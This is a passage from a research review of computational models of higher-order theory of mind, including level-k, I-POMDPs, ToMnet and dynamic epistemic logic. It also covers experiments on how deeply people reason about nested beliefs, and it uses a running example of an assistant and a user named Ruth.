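A simpler agent keeps one prediction for each order of theory of mind and a number between 0 and 1 for how much it trusts that prediction. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, put such agents into Colored Trails, a board game in which players spend coloured chips to move towards a goal. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each spare chip earns 5. Two rivals each make one offer to swap chips with a third player, the responder, without seeing the other's offer. The responder accepts whichever offer raises her score more, or refuses both. Everyone can see the board, the chips and the goals.

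A zero-order agent estimates the chance that the responder will accept an offer from how often she has done so before. In one of the paper's examples, two offers would each gain the agent 70 points, and it gives both a 0.123 chance of acceptance, so each has an expected gain of 8.61 points. The responder would lose 10 points from one offer and gain 55 from the other, but the agent ignores her goal, so it values the offers equally and picks one at random.

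A first-order agent imagines itself in that rival's position. It expects the rival to make the responder an offer worth 55 points to her half the time, and one she will refuse the other half. If the agent also offers her 55, it wins three times in four and gains 75 points each time, for an average of 56.25. If it offers her 60, it wins every time and gains 70, so it offers 60.

A second-order agent expects its rival to reason like this and offer 60. If the agent offered more, it would have to give away chips it needs and would gain only 5. Matching the offer of 60 gives it an even chance of gaining 65, an expected gain of 32.5, so it matches.

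An agent that can reason at order k blends the orders available to it:

value of an offer = (1 − c_k) × value by the lower orders + c_k × value by order k

Here c_k is its confidence in order k. After each game it looks at the rival's real offer and asks how good that offer would have seemed to the rival it had imagined, one order below:

new c_k = (1 − λ) × old c_k + λ × (value of the real offer ÷ value of the best offer)

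Both values are those the imagined rival would have assigned. The learning speed, λ, is 0.1 in the main simulations. If confidence is 1 and the real offer would have seemed half as good as the best one, confidence falls to 0.95. After enough such drops, the agent falls back on a lower order of theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues chose this rule over Bayes' rule because the rival may be changing its own order too.

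### Working out how deep the partner goes

Other models assign a probability to each possible depth of reasoning and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule. *Social behavioural adaptation in Autism* (Forgeot d'Arc, Devaine and Daunizeau, 2020) used one such model, k-ToM, to build opponents for autistic and non-autistic adults. The two players repeatedly choose between two hiding places. One tries to pick the same place as their opponent, and the other tries to pick a different one.

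A 0-ToM agent tracks how often its opponent picks each place, on a log-odds scale:

new estimate = old estimate + uncertainty × (what the opponent did − the predicted probability)

A 0-ToM agent gives recent choices more weight when it thinks its opponent is more changeable. A 1-ToM agent assumes that its opponent is 0-ToM, and uses the opponent's choices to estimate how fast it learns and how randomly it acts. An agent at 2-ToM or above considers that its opponent could be at any lower depth. Suppose a 2-ToM agent thinks 0-ToM and 1-ToM opponents are equally likely, and calculates that a 0-ToM opponent would hide on the left with probability 0.8 and a 1-ToM opponent with probability 0.3. If the opponent hides on the left, the agent raises its probability that the opponent is 0-ToM from 0.5 to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73.

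All these agents have the same two free parameters, so a deeper one can't fit people's choices better just because it has more of them. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues also describe influence learning, a less computationally demanding strategy that adjusts a simple tally for the effect of the player's last move on the opponent. In simulations, it beats 0-ToM but loses to every agent that models beliefs.

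Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008), in *Game Theory of Mind*, model games in which players take turns moving around a board. A position's value to a player is the reward that player can expect from there onwards. This depends on how the partner will move, which depends on the partner's values, and so on. Yoshida and colleagues count orders from 1, so a first-order player ignores the partner's goals and a second-order player assumes the partner is first-order. The next four paragraphs count orders the same way.

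The game is a stag hunt. Either hunter can catch a rabbit alone, but a stag is worth more and takes both hunters to catch. In simulations, pairs that reasoned at low orders of theory of mind went for the rabbit and pairs that reasoned at high orders went for the stag, although the rewards were the same. A hunter who expects the partner to chase the stag has a reason to chase it too.

To find the partner's order, a player calculates how probable the partner's moves so far would be under each order, picks the most likely order, and plays one order above it. Each player considers partner orders only up to a cap, K, so it never plays above order K + 1. Two simulated players with caps of 4 and 3 identified each other's order after about 20 moves.

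Yoshida and colleagues then had six people play 40 rounds with each of two computer partners. The order-1 partner chased rabbits unless both hunters were near the stag, while the order-5 partner chased the stag even when a rabbit was close. A rabbit earned 10 points, a stag earned both hunters 20, and each move subtracted one. A model in which people infer their partner's order explained their choices better than one in which they stay at a fixed order. The model fit best when the inferred order was capped at 5, which would let a person play at order 6, one above the higher-order partner.

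That depth is somewhat doubtful because it was inferred from the pooled choices of six people. In a simpler simulated version of the hunt, the values were nearly identical from order 4 upwards, so it is hard to tell from choices there which high order a player is using. The paper also shows that a hunter who likes the partner to do well can behave exactly like a deep reasoner. People's adjustment to the two partners is better evidence, since a fixed taste for helping would not by itself produce it.

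CHASE (Cognitive Hierarchy Assessment), from *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), is a similar model for rock-paper-scissors and its variants. Its level-0 player tends to repeat moves it has made often recently. Suppose Anne and Sally have both been playing a lot of paper, and Anne wants to know Sally's level. At level 0, Sally would play paper again. At level 1, she would play scissors to beat Anne's paper. At level 2, she would expect Anne to play scissors, and so would play rock.

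Anne starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of Sally's possible levels. She assumes that Sally has an 80% chance of making the move her level predicts and a 10% chance of making each other move. When Sally plays rock, the probability of level 2 rises to 0.8 and the others fall to 0.1 each. A second move that only level 2 predicts would raise it to 0.97. Buergi and colleagues measure how far a belief shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the belief doesn't change. It is 0.46 for Anne's first update and would be 0.13 for the second, because the second move adds less information.

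The player in Yoshida's model assumes its opponent reasons at the most likely level, whereas a CHASE player weights its predictions by the probability of each level before choosing a move. Across nine datasets from 553 people, CHASE explained choices better than models that learn only from rewards or from the opponent's habits.

### When another order pays

In competition, a further order of theory of mind gives an agent an advantage until its opponent catches up. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an I-POMDP for a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it while the seller watches. The seller then prices another apple and another orange, and the buyer must buy one. The seller knows the length of each walk but not the buyer's tastes. The two fruits' values to the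 buyer add up to 10. So do the costs of the two walks, and so do the two prices.

Take a buyer who values an apple at 8 and an orange at 2, with a walk that costs 7 to the apple and 3 to the orange. Assume that buyers always take the better option and that the seller starts out thinking every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. The paper's equations then give these results:

- A zero-order buyer takes the apple and gains 1. The seller infers that apples are worth more than 7 to this buyer and charges 7. The buyer gains 1 again, for a total of 2.
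- A second-order buyer thinks about what the seller will infer, takes the orange and loses 1. The seller infers that apples are worth less than 7 and charges 4.25. The buyer then gains 3.75, for a total of 2.75.
- A third-order seller knows that any buyer who values an apple below about 8.4 would take the orange first. It charges 4.59 for the apple, and the trick now earns 2.41.

The buyers and sellers only maximise their earnings and have no built-in inclination to lie or be suspicious. Alon and colleagues find that maximising earnings is enough to make buyers disguise their preferences and sellers discount what buyers seem to reveal.

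In the Colored Trails negotiations, the benefit of first-order theory of mind depended heavily on how much changed between games. In each run, the agents played 1,000 practice games and then one that counted, and de Weerd and colleagues averaged the results over 5,000 runs. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a zero-order agent facing a zero-order rival gained about 15 points, and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When all three changed every game, the zero-order agent gained nothing and the first-order agent gained 22. Against rivals who used theory of mind, second- and third-order theory of mind brought smaller additional gains. Fourth-order theory of mind brought no measurable further gain in any setting.

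The paper concludes that theory of mind is most useful in unpredictable environments. But much of its measured advantage over the zero-order agent comes from how that agent was designed. The zero-order agent keeps a separate record for each of the 5^25 possible board arrangements, so it almost never sees the same one twice. After 1,000 games, it still proposes to take all the responder's chips and give none in return. An agent that learned only that lopsided offers fail would do better, without attributing a goal to anyone.

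Higher-order reasoning sometimes benefited the responder instead of the agents who used it. When the board stayed the same, two zero-order rivals gained 15.0 points each and the responder gained 21.4. Two second-order rivals gained 14.4 each and the responder gained 28.1, because the rivals outbid each other. In an earlier version of the game, two agents took turns making offers until they agreed, and their scores did not keep rising with their order of theory of mind. De Weerd and colleagues suspect that repeated offers on the same board gave the zero-order agents more chances to learn.

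When partners want the same thing, the best depth of theory of mind depends on each partner's role. In the tacit communication game of de Weerd and colleagues, a Sender moves a token around a grid of nine tiles. The token has to finish on the Sender's goal tile, and its route has to show the Receiver which tile to go to. The table gives the average number of failed attempts before a pair had succeeded with all 56 combinations of goals. The first figure in each cell is for Senders who prefer short routes, and the second is for Senders who prefer short routes that pass over the Receiver's goal tile.

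| | Receiver at order 0 | Receiver at order 1 | Receiver at order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender at order 0 | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
| Sender at order 1 | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
| Sender at order 2 | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

Two zero-order agents do worse than random guessing. Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left, left to mean tile 3, and the Receiver wrongly goes to tile 6. The Sender now expects the same route to lead the Receiver to tile 6 again. But the Receiver has learned only that tile 6 was wrong, so next time it goes somewhere else. A first-order Receiver avoids this by working out that the Sender will use the route to mean tile 6 from now on.

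Second-order theory of mind helps the Sender when both agents expect routes to pass over the Receiver's tile. The route above crosses tiles 6 and 3 before ending on tile 1, so a first-order Receiver could take it to mean either tile. Going up, right, left, left also ends on tile 1, but it can only mean tile 3, because there is a shorter way to indicate tile 2. A second-order Sender foresees this and picks the clear route, and the pair never fails. But when Senders consider only the length of the route, no pair does better than a zero-order Sender with a first-order Receiver. If that Sender also uses first-order theory of mind, failures rise from 49 to 139.

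Simulated evolution gives similar results. When populations of k-ToM-style agents play hide-and-seek and those that score better reproduce more, only the highest order survives. In a game where two players want to meet but each prefers a different place, the population settles at two-thirds second-order agents and one-third first-order. In their negotiation paper, De Weerd and colleagues suggest this is because competitors try to be hard to predict, while cooperating partners try to be easy to predict. A person and an assistant who share a goal are more like cooperating partners, so additional orders of theory of mind should usually help them less than they would help a buyer and a seller.

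### What nesting costs

In an I-POMDP, each candidate model of the partner is a planning problem, and at higher levels each of these problems contains further candidate models. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that with M candidates at every level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l single-agent problems. With ten candidates, that means about 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, and no fast general method is known for problems of this kind.

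The number of candidate models also grows over time. The assistant began with two models of Ruth but needed three after one log entry, because the worried Ruth could have either found the file or found it missing. Perez Barrenechea (2007), in *Anytime Point Based Approximations for Interactive POMDPs*, considers exact solutions feasible only in the simplest settings. A point-based method instead finds the best plan for each belief in a selected set and reuses those plans for nearby beliefs.

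Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace the full set of probabilities with a random sample. Each sampled item, or particle, holds one world state and one model of the partner, and the partner's own beliefs are a smaller sample inside it. To update the sample, the method picks an action and an observation for each imagined partner, revises that partner's beliefs in the same way one level down, and then keeps more copies of the particles that fit what the agent itself has seen. This reduces the number of beliefs to track but not the number of possible plans, so the method also limits its look-ahead to observations that are likely to occur.

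Another way to save work is to merge candidate models that would act alike. Ruth will check the folder whenever she puts the chance of an unsaved file above 10%, since 0.1 × 20 minutes equals the 2 minutes that checking takes. To predict whether she checks, the assistant therefore needs only two models of Ruth, one in which her estimate is above 10% and one in which it is below. Doshi and colleagues group models that are likely to behave alike and keep a few representatives of each group, with a bound on the error this can cause. The grouping depends on which decision the assistant is predicting. A Ruth who puts the chance at 15% and a Ruth who puts it at 90% would both check the folder, but only the second might start retyping her chapter before she looks.

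Level-k, Yoshida's model, CHASE and de Weerd's negotiators avoid most of this computation because their players see the same board and the same moves. A player can be unsure how deeply a partner reasons, but not what the partner has privately seen, so each further order adds roughly one more prediction instead of multiplying the whole problem. But none of these models can represent private information such as Ruth's email from the storage service, which the assistant couldn't read.

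## Models built from neural networks, logic and simplified beliefs

Tavella, Manzi and colleagues argue in *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind* (2024) that most computational models of theory of mind stop at the first order. They review three models in which a program observes one agent moving around a grid and predicts what the agent will do. One infers the agent's beliefs and desires from its moves, one relies on remembered cases (instance-based learning), and one uses neural networks.

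Their claim holds for models of this kind but not for the whole field. I-POMDPs had gone beyond the first order almost twenty years earlier, and *A computational cognitive modeling approach* (Arslan, 2017) modelled how children develop second-order theory of mind. But the designer of an I-POMDP has to spell out how the partner might reason, whereas a neural network could perhaps learn this from examples.

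### Learning from behaviour

Tavella and colleagues want to extend a network called ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It watches agents in small grids containing walls and coloured objects, and has three parts:

1. The character network reads recordings of what an agent did in earlier grids and turns them into a short list of numbers. These might reflect that the agent likes blue objects, or that it takes whatever is closest.
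2. The mental-state network reads the agent's moves so far in the current grid, along with the first list, and produces a second list.
3. The prediction network takes both lists and the current grid. It gives probabilities for the agent's next move, for which object it will take and for which squares it will visit.

The three parts train together on the accuracy of the predictions. Nobody tells the network which numbers should stand for a belief.

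To test for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that could see only two squares in each direction. Each agent had to reach a first stop before taking its favourite object. Sometimes the objects swapped places when the agent reached that stop. If the agent saw the swap, it usually stopped heading for the object's old location. If the swap happened out of sight, it still headed there. ToMnet could see the whole grid, but it correctly predicted that unseen swaps would make little difference to the agent's next move.

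The network made much the same predictions even when its training had included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an implicit understanding of false beliefs can come just from watching competent agents. A simpler explanation is that the network learned which parts of a grid affect an agent's next move, without representing beliefs.

They then trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. It correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would report more false beliefs. But this training requires a record of what each agent believes, and nobody has one for a person like Ruth. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no network could predict someone's beliefs about every aspect of the world.

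ToMnet's agents were also alone in their grids, so they had no other minds to think about. Tavella and colleagues propose two designs that add a second agent. In one, a single network receives both agents' paths and makes predictions about both. In the other, one network predicts what the first agent will do, and a second network combines that prediction with information about the second agent. The second design models the two agents separately but doubles the size of the model.

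The proposed test would use a black agent and a green agent, each of which visits a first stop before its final goal. The black agent has to get between the green agent and its target, and the position of the green agent's first stop determines whether the black agent can see it. The target may then move. The network has to predict where the black agent thinks the green agent thinks the target is.

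In one of the proposed cases, both agents see the target move, but the black agent doesn't know where the green agent is. It therefore can't tell whether the green agent saw the move, and the best answer may be a probability rather than a place. Training would also be harder than for ToMnet, which learned about beliefs from agents that reported where objects were. Here the black agent would have to report what it thinks the green agent believes, so it would already need first-order theory of mind. The proposal includes no method for building such an agent.

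Tavella and colleagues presented no results, and do not appear to have published any from either design since. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) has a similar test for models that can process video. The model is shown two agents moving between coloured rooms and has to identify where one believes the other thinks it is.

The closest result on learning is in Wang and Wang's (2025) *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*. They trained a small language model only on stories with first-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks an object is. After it learned to answer these almost perfectly, they asked it second-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks Jack thinks the object is, and third-order ones.

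Guessing among the three containers would be right 33% of the time. The model averaged 56% to 79% on second-order questions and 46% to 69% on third-order ones, depending on how complicated the stories were. A version about three times as large scored above 80% on both. Wang and Wang conclude that a network can extend first-order theory of mind to higher orders without first acquiring general knowledge or advanced reasoning skills.

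Guessing is a weak baseline, though, and these scores may overstate how well the model handles nested beliefs. If Oliver and Jack saw the same events, Oliver's belief about Jack's belief will often match what Jack really believes, so a model that ignored Oliver would still get the right answer. The model also works from written stories, while Tavella and colleagues want a network that learns from watching agents move.

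### Keeping a record of who saw what

Dynamic epistemic logic uses exact rules for how an event changes what each person believes, including what they believe about each other, so it needs no training examples. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander put it on Pepper, a humanoid robot that watched people move coloured cubes between boxes.

The robot stores a set of possible worlds, each specifying where the cubes are. For each person, it also stores arrows from each world to the worlds that person would consider possible if that first world were the real one. A person believes something if it is true in every world their arrows lead to from the real one.

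When something happens, the robot makes a "before" copy of this structure, in which the event hasn't happened, and an "after" copy, in which it has. For people who saw the event, arrows that start in the after copy stay there. For people who missed it, those arrows lead back to the before copy, where everyone's beliefs about everyone else are also unchanged.

Dissing and Bolander made up a second-order task to test this. It involves three people, here called Adam, Beth and Carl. All three are in the room at the start, when the cube is in box 1, and everyone always knows who is present.

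| What happens | Who sees the cube move | Cube is in | Adam thinks | Beth thinks | Adam thinks Beth thinks | Beth thinks Adam thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| Adam leaves and Beth moves the cube | Beth, Carl | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| Beth leaves and Carl moves it back | Carl | Box 1 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 1 |
| Adam returns, moves it and leaves | Adam, Carl | Box 2 | Box 2 | Box 2 | Box 1 | Box 1 |

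At the end, Adam and Beth both know where the cube is, but each is wrong about what the other believes. To find out what Adam thinks Beth thinks, the robot follows Adam's arrow from the real world to a world with the cube in box 2. From there it follows Beth's arrow, which leads to a world with the cube in box 1 because she missed Adam's move. For a third-order question, it follows one more arrow.

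The robot can follow any number of arrows, so it can answer questions of any order. The final structure contains only four worlds. Each new event can at most double the number of worlds, and higher-order questions add none. In an I-POMDP, by contrast, each further order multiplies the number of planning problems to solve.

The example depends on Carl's move. If he had left the cube in box 2, Adam would have come back and found box 1 empty. All of Adam's arrows would then lead to worlds he could see were wrong, and this version of the logic can't add new arrows. Dissing and Bolander suggest moving to plausibility models, which rank the possible worlds so that a person who turns out to be wrong can fall back on a less likely one.

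Ruth's assistant would need such a fallback because her message corrects a false belief it held about her. The robot also assumes it has seen everything relevant, but the assistant had not.

Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot tried the first-order task in pairs. The robot correctly identified the false belief in all 25 trials, although in most of them someone had to repeat an action the cameras had missed, usually because a cube had moved too fast. The researchers acted out the second-order task for the robot, and it passed without extra programming. These tests show that the robot can keep an accurate record when it sees every event, but not how well it would do with people who were in the room but not paying attention.

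*Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) addresses that problem by modelling what each person attends to. It warns that a robot on a rescue team might wrongly assume that a human colleague has noticed a danger.

Pepper could also use its record to help people. When someone reached for a box, it checked whether they wrongly believed that a cube was inside, and told them where the cube was only if they did. This takes only first-order theory of mind, so the demonstration doesn't show that recording higher-order beliefs makes the robot more helpful.

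Later work uses the logic for planning as well as for answering questions. In *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) had a robot plan from its partner's perspective so the two could coordinate without agreeing on a plan first. *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026) applies a simplified version to teams of robots that can't communicate. Each robot keeps a yes-or-no record of whether it believes each teammate has discovered a task, and uses this to predict what the others will do.

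### Separate models of oneself and one's partners

Pepper's logic represents different possibilities but not how likely each one is. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, use probabilities instead and infer people's beliefs from what they write.

Westby and Riedl used data from 145 people who had worked in teams of five to solve an imaginary art theft. Each person received one clue that everyone had and one that no one else had. Teammates could then chat for five minutes, though many people could message only some of their teammates. Afterward, each person named one of five suspects. Westby and Riedl later assigned each person a simulated agent that read the messages that person had sent and received.

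The agent's Ego Model holds its person's beliefs about the culprit. It starts from that person's clues and changes with the messages they send. The agent also has an Alter Model for each chat partner, which starts with all suspects equally likely and changes with that partner's messages. The agent combines them as follows:

probability of a suspect ∝ Ego probability × (each Alter probability)^α

If α is 0, the agent ignores its partners' beliefs, and if α is 1, it gives each partner's beliefs as much weight as its own. Suppose only two suspects remain, and the probability that the gardener did it is 0.4 in the Ego Model and 0.8 in the Alter Model for the agent's only partner. The combined probability is 0.4 if α is 0, about 0.57 if α is 0.5, and about 0.73 if α is 1.

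The full model gave the same answer as the person 75% of the time. A version without Alter Models matched 73% of the time, but the full model fitted the data much better on a statistical measure that accounts for the confidence of each prediction. Westby and Riedl regard this as strong evidence that people model their teammates' minds. But someone who receives a message such as "it might be the gardener" could treat it as evidence about the crime without considering what the sender believes, and the data don't show which of these people did.

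The agents make clearer use of the Alter Models when they choose what to say. In a further simulation, each agent could send each partner one message that its person had sent or received. It chose the message that would bring the partner's estimated beliefs closest to its own. Choosing messages this way raised the share of correct answers from 77% to 82%, while choosing them at random raised it to 79%. Only simulated agents received these messages, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to them.

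An agent uses first-order theory of mind when it estimates what a partner believes about the culprit. When Westby and Riedl use that estimate to explain a person's answer, it becomes second-order, because it then represents what that person thinks the partner thinks. But the original teams were all human, so nobody in the data had beliefs about an AI.

### Replacing many beliefs with a few

A long collaboration produces more beliefs than an agent can easily keep track of. *Abstracting Minds* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2022) proposes summarising them as broader attitudes such as respect or trust. In its example, an AI doctor works with a human doctor. The AI knows that she went to a leading medical school and recently won an award, and believes that she has never made a wrong diagnosis. It concludes that she is excellent, and therefore that it respects her. If they disagree, it can defer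 to her without reviewing all this evidence again.

The AI can also apply the procedure from her point of view. If it believes that she knows about its record, it can conclude that she respects it. Erdogan and colleagues call this recursive, but it is first-order in the sense used here, because the AI attributes mental states only to her.

Roles, norms and values supply many of the rules:

- **Roles** let the AI trust a colleague because she is a doctor, even if they have never worked together.
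- **Norms** tell it what to expect. A patient should give a doctor all the relevant information, so a patient who lies may not trust her.
- **Values** help it guess what people leave out. A doctor who values tradition may avoid personal questions, and so never learn that her patient travels a lot.

*TOMA* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) puts these rules into epistemic logic. In one example, which uses second-order theory of mind, the AI believes that a patient has lied to the doctor. It has a rule that patients who lie to a doctor don't trust her, so it concludes that this patient doesn't trust the doctor. It also believes that the doctor thinks the patient does trust her. Because of this conflict, it warns her to treat the interview with caution and suggests consulting a colleague.

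The rule can be wrong because, as the paper notes, patients also lie out of shame. The AI has no probabilities for weighing that explanation against the other. Erdogan and colleagues accept that their method is less precise than a POMDP, but argue that it needs less computation and that its reasoning is easier for people to understand. They also warn that abstractions can miss important details or fall behind when a situation changes quickly.

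The assistant could not tell from a summary such as "Ruth trusts me" whether she knows about the failed save. The summary might help more with dividing the work, which depends on a fairly stable opinion about who writes well. The framework lets an agent keep its individual beliefs alongside the summaries, so the assistant could use both.

Erdogan, Verbrugge and Yolum tested the approach in simulations with several agents in *Computational Theory of Mind with Abstractions for Effective Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024). Erdogan's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Computational Theory of Mind for Effective Hybrid Intelligence*, reports further simulations in which agents using the approach to reason about privacy handled conflicts over group decisions better than simpler strategies did. These simulations don't show whether people find such agents easier to work with.

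### How the families compare

| Family | What it needs | How deep it goes | How it handles uncertainty | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | Payoffs and a rule for level 0 | Any chosen level | Some versions estimate the partner's level | Researchers have fitted it to people's choices in games |
| I-POMDP | Possible models of the partner, and how the world responds to actions | Any chosen order, at a steeply rising cost | Probabilities for events and for the partner's beliefs | People have taught a second-order agent |
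| Neural networks that watch agents | Many recordings of similar agents, and their reported beliefs if it is to predict beliefs | First order, with second order proposed | Probabilities for moves, goals and beliefs | None for ToMnet |
| Dynamic epistemic logic | A complete record of events and who saw them | Any order | Several possible worlds, without probabilities | 50 people in a first-order task |
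| Models of self and partner | Clues and chat messages, coded by hand | First order, or second when explaining a person's answer | Probabilities for each answer | Compared with 145 people's past answers |
| Belief abstraction | Beliefs, and rules linking them to attitudes | Any order in principle, second in the examples | Separates knowledge from belief, without probabilities | None, only simulations |

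A model that can represent more orders of belief is not necessarily more useful to Ruth. Pepper's logic could represent a tenth-order belief, but if it had no record of her email, it would infer that she still thinks the file is saved. An I-POMDP could assign a 30% probability to her having heard about the failure some other way, if its designer had included that possibility. A trained network might learn that people often hear about failures by email, but only if its training data included enough such cases.

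Of these systems, Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting program has come closest to directly testing with people what a second-order model adds. The teacher in their task already knows the rule, so a first-order model of the teacher would add nothing to a zero-order one, and any gain must come from the second-order model.

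## Experiments on how deeply people reason about other minds, human and artificial

Dissing and Bolander's robot can reason about nested beliefs to any depth. People have a limit, but it is hard to measure because someone who stops early often gives the same answer as someone who reasons further.

### How far people get with a story

Since the late 1990s, psychologists have given adults stories about several characters and asked them to mark long statements about who thinks what as true or false. Most adults seemed to keep track of four or five nested minds, and some managed eight. This was surprising, because people rarely get past one or two steps in other recursive tasks, such as putting clauses inside clauses or outguessing an opponent for money.

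Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, argue that people could pass these tests by accident. They take a question about nine nested minds from an earlier study and list 16 ways to shorten it, by starting from either end and stopping after one to eight minds. Fourteen of the 16 lead to "false", the correct answer to the full question, so someone who followed only two of the minds could pass for a ninth-order reasoner.

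Wilson and colleagues therefore wrote stories in which stopping early usually leads to a wrong answer. In one of them, Peter leaves a drawing in a box. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush as a trick, and the wind blows it under the car while her back is turned. Several more moves follow, each known to only some of the family. The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. Participants could still see the story when they answered, and they chose from seven options, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

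The first study recruited 76 people online. They answered 80% of fifth-order questions correctly with the old stories and 17% with the new ones, and offering a $4 bonus made no difference. The second study recruited 74 people and used only the new stories. Participants scored 15% without help, while others scored 45% after the researchers offered them £10 for a perfect set of answers, suggested using pen and paper, and led them up to the fifth-order question one mind at a time. Even with this help, the first and second orders were the only ones at which a majority answered correctly on both stories.

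One likely reason is that the number of possibilities grows quickly. With A characters, L things that each could believe and R nested minds, there are A × L × (A × L − L)^(R−1) combinations. Two characters and two hiding places give 4 combinations at the first order and 64 at the fifth. But a reader only has to follow the one chain of beliefs in the question, so the formula is a better measure of how many ways a reader could go wrong than of how much work a correct answer takes.

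Most adults can form a second-order thought like Ruth's, "the assistant thinks I think the file is saved". Most people in these studies began to fail at third-order reasoning, which Ruth uses to guess how the assistant will word the news.

### When shared knowledge feels like common knowledge

The best choice in a coordination game depends partly on how deeply the partner reasons, whereas a question about a story has one right answer regardless of what other people would say.

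Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, devised a game in which no finite depth of shared knowledge is enough. Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, and neither knows who came first. If both arrive before 9:00, they have time to meet for coffee in the canteen. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go straight to the office. The colleagues can't communicate, and ending up in different places is far worse than missing coffee.

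If Nora arrives at 8:50, her colleague arrives at either 8:40 or 9:00. A colleague who arrives at 9:00 has to go to the office, so the office is the safer choice for Nora too. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows they are both in time. But her colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and chosen the office for that reason, so the canteen is not safe at 8:40 either. The same argument rules out the canteen at 8:30, at 8:20 and after every earlier bus. Each step back adds one layer of shared knowledge that there is time for coffee, but this fact never becomes common knowledge. The only rule that guarantees the two colleagues end up in the same place is for both always to go to the office.

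In the main experiment, 680 online workers played in pairs for up to ten rounds. Each started with $10 and lost some of it every round. A player who was very certain of the partner's choice lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they chose differently. A pair who always went to their offices could have kept $9.80 each. The average player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with money left. In two further experiments, 122 Danish students on AI courses played up to 30 rounds without real money and did only slightly better.

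About 90% of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did when they arrived at 8:50. These shares hardly changed over the rounds. Bolander and colleagues conclude that people treat one or two levels of shared knowledge as if they were common knowledge.

The choices alone don't prove this, because a very deep reasoner who knew how the others played would have chosen much the same way. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has a partner who arrived at either 8:30 or 8:50. Partners who arrived at 8:30 almost always went to the canteen, and those who arrived at 8:50 went half the time, so going to the canteen matches the partner's choice about 75% of the time. For someone who arrives at 8:50, the canteen matches about 45% of the time and the office about 55%, and players split about evenly between the two.

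The answers people gave afterwards are better evidence. The researchers asked what time would be safe if the two colleagues could agree on one in advance. Fewer than 4% correctly said that no time would be safe. An agreement would remove any doubt about how the partner reasons, but one colleague could still arrive just before the agreed limit and the other just after it. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it would be common knowledge that both were in time, although some may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

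People respond differently when knowledge is common. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues had pairs of people play a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit, or they could make hot dogs and buns together for a larger profit, which they would get only if both chose to work together. In some rounds, each player learned separately that working together would pay. In others, a messenger told them both, or a loudspeaker announced it. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% of players tried to work together when the knowledge was private, 50% when it was shared and 85% when it was common.

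A loudspeaker announcement might prompt people to cooperate without making them think about minds at all. De Freitas and colleagues point out that corals use the full moon as a signal to release their eggs and sperm together. In the second study of their paper on common knowledge, they therefore asked 57 people about beliefs directly. Participants saw cartoons of two security guards who both see a student spill coffee. In one version, the guards stand in the open and see each other looking. In another, bookshelves hide them from each other. The researchers asked whether one guard would have good reason to hold a belief with 18 nested layers. For the guards in the open, 89.5% of participants said yes, compared with 17.5% for the hidden guards. So people connect public events with nested beliefs, even when the beliefs have too many layers to think through.

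People also attribute higher-order beliefs too readily. On average, participants were 30% to 36% certain that the hidden guards had beliefs about each other's knowledge, though the guards had no grounds for any. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third spotted it. The canteen players may have made it too, since at 8:10 it probably felt obvious to everyone that there was time for coffee, even though nothing in their game was public.

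### Reading a player's order from the moves

Games show how people act on their reasoning, but researchers must infer the order of theory of mind from the moves alone. Matching pennies, which children also play as hide-and-seek, shows why this is difficult. A hider picks left or right, and a seeker tries to pick the same side. Suppose the hider picked left last time and both players remember only the last round.

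| Hider | Expects the seeker to look | Next place if the seeker found them | Next place if the seeker missed them | Habit that produces the same moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | In the same place as last time | Right | Left | Stay after a win, move after a loss |
| Order 1 | Where the hider was last time | Right | Right | Always move |
| Order 2 | Where an order-0 hider would go | Left | Right | Move after a win, stay after a loss |
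| Order 3 | Where an order-1 hider would go | Left | Left | Never move |

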